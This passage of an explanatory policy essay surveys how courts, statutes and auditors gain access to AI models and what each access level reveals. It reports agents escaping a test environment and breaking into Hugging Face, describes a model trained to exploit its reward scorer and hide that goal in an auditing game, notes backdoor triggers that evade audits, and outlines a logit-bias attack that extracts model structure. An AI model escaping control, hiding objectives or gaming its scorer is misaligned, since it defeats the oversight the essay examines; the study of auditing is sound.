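Under the EU court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, rather than decide for itself whether to withhold it. That body then weighs the company's interest against the person's right to understand and contest the decision. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs to exercise that right effectively. For instance, it might let a company withhold its exact weights but make it reveal that the customer's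 address had lowered her score. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy.

The weighing must take place case by case, and it should not leave the person with nothing. The EU court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In the European procedure, the neutral body sees the secret first and then decides what the person needs, whereas in *Chubbs* the defendant had to prove a need for the code before any outsider saw it.

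The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should also verify that the company's explanation was accurate. The judgment leaves this open, because its answer covers only the balancing of rights. An authority with the formula and CK's data could easily recalculate her score, but the judgment does not expressly require it to.

Recalculation would also be harder with a large AI model. Such a model has no short list of factors, and an official who received its weights could not tell from them why an application was refused. If the company provided a way to run the model, the official could still submit the same application with a different address and see whether the answer changed. But the right covers only automated decisions about a particular person, so nobody could use it to find out whether a chatbot would help build a weapon.

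### OpenAI and Anthropic: inspection by the opponent's experts

Authors and news organisations have sued AI developers for copying their work to train models. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a process called discovery, so these suits have given outsiders access to material that developers show almost nobody. According to Futurism, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay were the first outsiders OpenAI allowed to view its training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge in California adopted the two sides' agreed terms, which required a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) notes that the court in The New York Times' separate case allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code under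 similar conditions.

The terms for inspecting Anthropic's files are public in more detail. Three authors led by Andrea Bartz sued the company, and in February 2025 the two sides submitted an agreed procedure for training data and source code, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025). It works as follows:

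1. The authors' side names each reviewer at least three days before that person's first visit. Reviewers sign a non-disclosure agreement, show official photo identification and record when they enter and leave.
2. They work at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or another secure place it chooses, on a computer with no internet connection. They may not bring phones, cameras or storage drives.
3. The computer has the programming language Python and several tools for analysing data and text. Reviewers can ask for more software five days ahead.
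4. Reviewers can take notes by hand or on a separate computer. The notes may identify particular files but may not copy their contents.
5. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying or recording.
6. To take an excerpt away for use in court papers, reviewers save it in a special folder with its file name and location. Anthropic has five business days to supply it or object, and a judge can settle the dispute.

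These terms give a reviewer much more than the handwritten notes that Cybergenetics offered to allow in *Pickett*. An expert can use Python to search an enormous collection for thousands of book titles, which nobody could do by reading. But the procedure covers searching files and has no terms for running or querying a model. Anthropic's lawyers are also not supposed to read reviewers' notes, but they gain some insight into their opponents' strategy because they can see from each request for an excerpt what the other side found interesting.

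The hardest disputes have been over ChatGPT conversations, because users as well as the developer have information they want kept private. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, including those it would normally have deleted at users' request. The next month District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes Stein as calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright.

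Wang wanted to know whether deleted conversations differed from the rest. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), which OpenAI had to draft, set out a test that would have revealed very little to the newspapers. OpenAI would draw two random samples of five million rows each, one from all conversations in a month and one from those that users had kept. It would search user prompts for the newspapers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". The newspapers' outside lawyers would receive only the number of hits.

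This design protects privacy well but is a weak test. A user who pasted the start of an article and asked for the rest might never name the newspaper. The first sample also mixes deleted conversations with kept ones, which hides any difference between them. Suppose a term appears in one in 10,000 kept rows and twice as often in deleted rows, and users delete a tenth of the total. The kept sample would produce about 500 hits and the mixed sample about 550, a gap small enough to arise by chance. A sample of deleted conversations alone would produce about 1,000.

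The news organisations also wanted to read actual conversations. OpenAI offered to run a search and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs, but Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected, and in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) it complained that Wang had also ordered it to give the same logs to the authors suing as a class. Stein upheld the order for the news organisations in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

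That ruling matters for verification in general because an outsider who receives only the conversations a company's own search has found cannot tell what the search missed. The outsider also cannot calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces an article, because that requires the ordinary conversations too. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Twenty million is a tiny fraction of them, but a representative sample of that size is more than enough to estimate a rate.

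In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. These logs are valuable because tests of the filtered product could not show what the unfiltered one had done. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal.

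The plaintiffs say they still did not get a fair inspection. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting conversation logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, they show a weakness in any such inspection, because an expert in a secure room may not know that the developer has a better tool.

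Some of what the lawyers saw has since become public. In September 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) described newly unsealed records in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

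### Who learns what

| Remedy | Who sees the secret | What the affected person learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the use | Nobody, as a result of the ruling | That the public body cannot rely on the system | Why the court objected to it |
| Showing a neutral body | A data protection authority or court | An explanation, and any part of the secret the body releases | Usually nothing about the formula |
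| Inspection by opponents | Lawyers and experts bound to secrecy | What those lawyers may pass on | Whatever a judge unseals |

Stopping the use of a model makes its user bear the consequences of the uncertainty, but does not settle any claim about the model's behaviour, identity or training, or about whether its developer's safety conclusion is sound. Houston's teachers did not have to prove that their scores were wrong, because the district had no way to verify them.

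A neutral body can settle a process claim about how a company reached one decision. It could also check identity if it obtained something like the Vienna expert's list of other scores, because a formula that reproduced all of them would very probably be the one the company was using. It could test the system's behaviour in that person's case by changing one fact at a time. A single complaint is a poor way to test the broader conclusion that the system predicts who will pay their bills.

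Inspection by opponents can reveal the most about a model's training process and behaviour. Training files can show directly that a developer copied a particular book, and a good sample of logs can show how often a model repeated newspaper text. Inspection is less reliable for establishing the identity of what is being inspected. Dated logs tie an output to a period, but the *Bartz* procedure includes no step for confirming that the files on the offline computer are the ones Anthropic used for training, so reviewers have to trust the company to load the right data.

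A court could also examine a safety conclusion by hearing experts from both sides, if a case depended on it. Copyright plaintiffs can demand only evidence relevant to their own claims, which seldom includes a developer's tests for dangerous abilities. The confidentiality terms would also keep a reviewer who found signs of a safety failure from simply reporting them to a regulator.

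## What statutes let regulators and auditors see

A legislature can require a developer to show its safety tests to outsiders even if nobody has sued. By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, and a bill was before the US Congress. All of these texts require developers to document how they manage the gravest risks, but they differ on who may read the full version.

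| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside checker | What officials can see | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers over models began in August 2026 | Experts, if the Commission appoints them | Documents and the model itself, on request | A summary of the training content |
| California, SB 53 | In force | None required | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions |
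| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None required | Incident reports | The same kinds of document as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual auditor | Incident reports and the audit report | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Annual auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Unredacted documents and assessments | Redacted documents and assessments |

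### The European Union: documents first, then the model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) gives the European Commission direct powers over companies that put general-purpose models on the market. These companies must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and the computing power they used. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, they have further duties, such as testing for serious dangers. The Act presumes this risk once training takes more than 10^25 calculations.

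Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission need not suspect a violation first, but it must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. It could use this power to check a process claim, for instance by requesting a training compute figure and the records behind it.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access to the model through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs, or through other technical means, including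 source code.

The article does not explicitly mention weights, so the value of an evaluation will depend on how much the Commission can obtain as "other technical means". Neither article requires a developer to prove that the model behind the interface is the one its customers use.

Article 74(13) separately lets a national authority read the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. The authority must need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing and the company's documents must have failed to settle the question. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

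Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone who helps them apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, and it expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only what they strictly need, must guard it against intruders and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the Act gives the public no general right to read the technical documentation.

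The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with those duties. After only four months, the powers are easier to judge by their wording than by their use. A developer that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

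The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and of their safety report on each model, unless national security law prevents it. They publish summaries of these documents where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

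The Code also commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. After release, signatories commit to giving chosen evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning text, which developers now hide from customers. But a company does not have to use outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go without them before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified, an exception that could be easy to meet while few organisations have the skills. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

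### California: published documents and confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

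Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for these risks, protects its weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require developers to hire any. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and explains how much outside evaluators were involved.

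California also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The requirement covers systems that no customer can test. The office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

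SB 53 lets a developer redact documents that it publishes. Martinez points out in a law-review post that this right does not extend to other documents, so a developer cannot redact what it sends the state. But the developer writes the summary it sends, and it can leave out an awkward detail without indicating the omission. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

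*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But the law's provisions for verification are weak, since it gives no official the power to test a model, inspect a company's files or order an audit. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

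### One removed paragraph

Suppose a developer's framework contains a paragraph on biological weapons. It states that the company adds extra safeguards once a model helps untrained people complete 40% of the steps in a certain laboratory test, and that the company's current filter misses 3% of dangerous requests. The company deletes the paragraph before publishing the framework.

SB 53 allows the deletion only if it is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Publishing the miss rate might encourage attackers to keep trying, so the company has an argument for withholding it. Deleting the 40% threshold is harder to justify, because the threshold describes a company policy and would not help anyone get past the filter. A careful regulator might therefore allow the company to delete the miss rate but not the threshold.

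The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It might be enough for the developer to say that it removed "details of biological safeguards, for public safety". Readers would not learn from this that the missing text included the threshold at which the company takes more precautions.

SB 53 requires the developer to keep the full text for five years. The developer's own staff can read it, but the law does not require the developer to give a copy to the Office of Emergency Services, the state Attorney General or an independent reviewer. An outside evaluator can read the full text only if its contract with the developer allows it.

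The law also has no procedure for challenging a redaction. Members of the public can complain to the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General can sue. The Attorney General could argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the company had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. The state could demand the unredacted document as evidence once a lawsuit began, but before then investigators would need grounds to question text they had never seen, much as defendants had to show a need for source code they had never read.

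An employee could break this deadlock. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, it may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or use a contract to stop them. In practice, the state is most likely to learn what the paragraph contained if someone inside the company objects to its removal.

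The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be about $300 million. A company that feared embarrassment more than a fine could redact heavily and risk the fine.

### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly:

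- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

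Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model weights unless the theft led to an injury or another listed harm. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The definition was too narrow for this incident to trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

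The entry on deception comes closest to covering the break-in, but breaking into another company's computers does not in itself deceive the developer, and the behaviour must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials who rely on these reports will therefore hear about disasters more reliably than about near-misses. From January 2027, the public will get only an annual summary of reported incidents, without company names or trade secrets.

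### New York and Illinois

New York nearly required much more. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally included an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original version would also have required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, so those officials could have read any redacted passages without suing.

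Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law does not require audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and model reports.

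New York differs in giving a regulator the power to write rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. How much the office can see will depend partly on how it uses that authority.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which includes the audit requirement that New York dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the third such state law and goes significantly further than the others by requiring an independent audit every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate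 Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The law firm Akerman sees this as the main advance, since neither California nor New York has a clear way to check this. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

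This kind of audit can verify that a company followed its process without verifying its conclusion that the model is safe. If a company's framework requires one easy test before release, and the company runs it, the auditor must report that the company complied. The audit would still help with the deleted paragraph, because an auditor who could read the 40% threshold could check whether the company had added the promised safeguards. The public would learn the answer even if the threshold stayed secret.

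California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that one new law calls for a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, while another creates a public registry and bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

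### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed access rules are in a proposed law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set two levels of outside checking.

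Developers would need an annual compliance audit, similar to Illinois's, if over three years they had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer could restrict note-taking and copying, insist that the auditor work on its premises and require confidentiality. These terms resemble the inspection rules in the *Bartz* copyright case. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but could not make payment depend on the result.

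The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The bill calls precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a conclusion claim, and it is much harder to verify than a claim that a company followed its plan, because two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still weigh the benefits differently.

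The verifier would have a stronger position than an ordinary auditor in several ways:

1. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
2. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see.
3. The verifier would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hold back a bad result.
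4. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend use of the model.

The second rule is especially useful to outsiders. If readers learn that a verifier found no serious weakness but was not allowed to question the security team, they can judge how much confidence to place in the finding.

If a developer deleted the paragraph in the California example under this bill, it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of the framework, and its auditor could read the paragraph too. The public would still see only a description of the redaction and the reason for it. The bill would also let developers redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California's law lacks. A company could use this ground to hide almost any account of how its safeguards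 work, so the public might see less than under California's law, even though officials would see more.

The bill has a procedure for contesting redactions, but only in the licensed verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a deletion as overbroad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide, reading the original in private if necessary. Researchers, customers and journalists could not start a review. They also could not get the reports through a freedom of information request, because the US House text exempts them.

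The drafting is less clear about the annual audit. One clause requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy of the audit report, while the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. If the narrower clause prevailed, the government would see less of the audit report than of the framework the audit was based on.

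Reporting requirements would be broader than California's. Any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much harder to leave out under that wording.

The bill would give licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but they would have less to lose than accounting firms, which can pay heavily for a bad audit. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

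The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors. The clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The federal audit would replace the Illinois one, and states could no longer experiment with stricter rules of their own.

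### The White House Accord and the unpublished review framework

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

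The external auditor would assess whether the company's controls work, which is more demanding than checking whether it followed its own framework. But Mascellino reports that the findings go to the company's board, and doesn't mention a copy for the government or the public. The accord creates no legal duty, so a company could not be fined for giving its auditor very little. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

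The pledge now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If they meet these dates, auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them. The auditors' contracts will determine what they can see and publish.

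The federal government also has a voluntary procedure for reviewing certain powerful models before release, but it has kept the rules secret. Officials finished the framework on 1 August 2026, following an executive order in June, and previewed it to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories because smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

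The government could publish the framework's procedure and withhold any test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them. Keeping the framework from the public does not stop large companies from using it to prepare for a test, because the government had already shown it to them, and they have the most reason and the most money to prepare. Until people can read the rules, they learn very little from a statement that the government has reviewed a model, because they do not know what officials asked to see or what result would have counted as a failure.

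## Structured access and experiments on what each level of access reveals

The laws on frontier models do not specify how much of a model an evaluator should see. Researchers have since described levels of access and tried to measure what an evaluator gains from each one, usually by planting a flaw in a model and testing which evaluators can find it.

### Using a model without holding it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which first proposed the approach, starts from the observation that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can decide who uses the tool, for what purpose and how often, and can withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. It has no such control over someone who has downloaded the file.

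Releasing a model with a part missing is a poor substitute for structured access. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. People who respected the omission could not use the chatbot at all, but anyone determined enough could find replacement code online.

Shevlane mainly wanted to stop users from misusing models or removing their safeguards, but evaluators can use the same arrangement. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return only the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot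 copy the weights. The auditor might receive a mock model and mock data for debugging the tests before submitting them to run on the real model.

However, the company under examination runs the interface, so it can refuse a test, cap the number of queries or even return results from a different model. Shevlane recognised that structured access concentrates power in developers and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

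### Three access levels

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make it more concrete. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to work.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
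|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send inputs, read answers and reasoning text, switch off filters, and try versions without safety training | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, and how well its filters perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also read output probabilities and filter scores, and train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning) | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
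| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the numbers the model computes internally (activations), and fine-tune it towards any goal they choose | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

AL1 already gives an evaluator far more access than a customer gets. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a customer cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or has been trained to refuse. An evaluator with AL1 can put the same question to a version without safety training, or check the reasoning text for signs that the model had the answer.

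AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting its reply with "Yes", an evaluator who can only collect replies needs about 1,000 tries to see it once, while one who can read the output probabilities can measure that chance with a single query. Fine-tuning can also bring back an ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

At AL3 an evaluator can train a probe, a small detector that reads the activations and predicts something about the model, such as whether its reply is a lie. White-box access also provides gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. An evaluator can use gradients to search for an input that makes the model misbehave, instead of trying inputs blindly.

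Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government institutes filter scores and lists of known vulnerabilities. But as of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Time was also limited, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer evaluations have a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

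The information that comes with AL1 can also be limited. A developer may say only that its internal tests agree with the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI did for METR. The evaluator cannot check that claim by testing the model, because it has not seen the internal results.

### What each level can leak

Even queries reveal information about a model. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used ordinary API access to extract a model's training data, infer its characteristics and train other models on its outputs.

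Auditing a simple model can come close to copying it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. Their auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only send in invented patients and read the predicted risk. From the answers, it wrote formulas that reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. For the two neural networks where the researchers also tried giving it the weights, this raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

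A typical formula had 128 terms, and nobody could write out a frontier model that way. The comparable danger for a frontier model is distillation, and the campaigns Anthropic reported used millions of exchanges. An evaluator who sends a few thousand queries under an agreed limit poses a much smaller risk.

Output probabilities reveal more. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to work out part of the structure of commercial models. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities. The scores come from a simple calculation:

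scores = W × h

Here h is the list of numbers that the model's last internal layer produces for a given prompt, and W is a fixed table of weights. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. A large enough bonus moves an unlikely token into the visible list, and subtracting the bonus gives that token's original score relative to the others. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary produces the full list of scores for one prompt.

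If h contains 1,000 numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 1,000 patterns, however large the vocabulary is. Someone who collects enough lists can count the patterns and learn the model's width, which developers often keep secret. The attack needs both the probabilities and the bonus feature, so a developer could prevent this attack by giving an evaluator the probabilities without the feature.

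Fine-tuning and access to filters produce information that would help attackers. If an evaluator finds a set of examples that removes a model's safeguards, attackers could use the same examples to remove them again. A version of the model without safety training could also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. White-box access carries the greatest risk, because activations and gradients can help someone rebuild parts of the model.

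Withholding the weights does not fully protect them. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider might be able to reconstruct them from the products of weights and activations, although a small subset of the weights reveals little on its own. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

Developers can also log every query, issue accounts that expire, require confidentiality agreements and hold the most sensitive tests on their own premises. For material too sensitive to show at all, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditor. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already share their secrets with employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. An auditor with similar access and legal duties may be less likely than an employee to take those secrets to a rival.

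### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit, mainly because nobody can try enough inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Finding no failures in a sample therefore only limits how often the model fails on inputs of that kind. If an auditor sends n random prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ten thousand prompts without a failure would put it below 0.03%. But if a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its failure rate on random prompts is practically zero, and the auditor could send millions without seeing a failure.

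Queries also reach the model and its filters together, so an auditor may not know which one blocked a request. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When an auditor asks a language model to explain a decision, the explanation often does not match how the model made that decision.

One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect cases where the answers stay the same. If no detector could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, the auditor would have stronger evidence that politics makes no difference. The argument is sensible but depends on the detectors being good enough to find the information if it is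 there.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more value in black-box access, which they consider the minimum needed for an informative audit. Its results show how the system would actually behave, and the same test works on any model regardless of its internal design. They leave open when an auditor needs more access. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. The dispute is mostly about how much the extra access helps in practice.

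### Searching for planted secrets

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

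The game is only weak evidence for deeper access. One team with limited access failed once, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the outcome does not show which of the two helped. This matters for trade secrets because a company might allow tests on its model's activations but refuse access to its training data.

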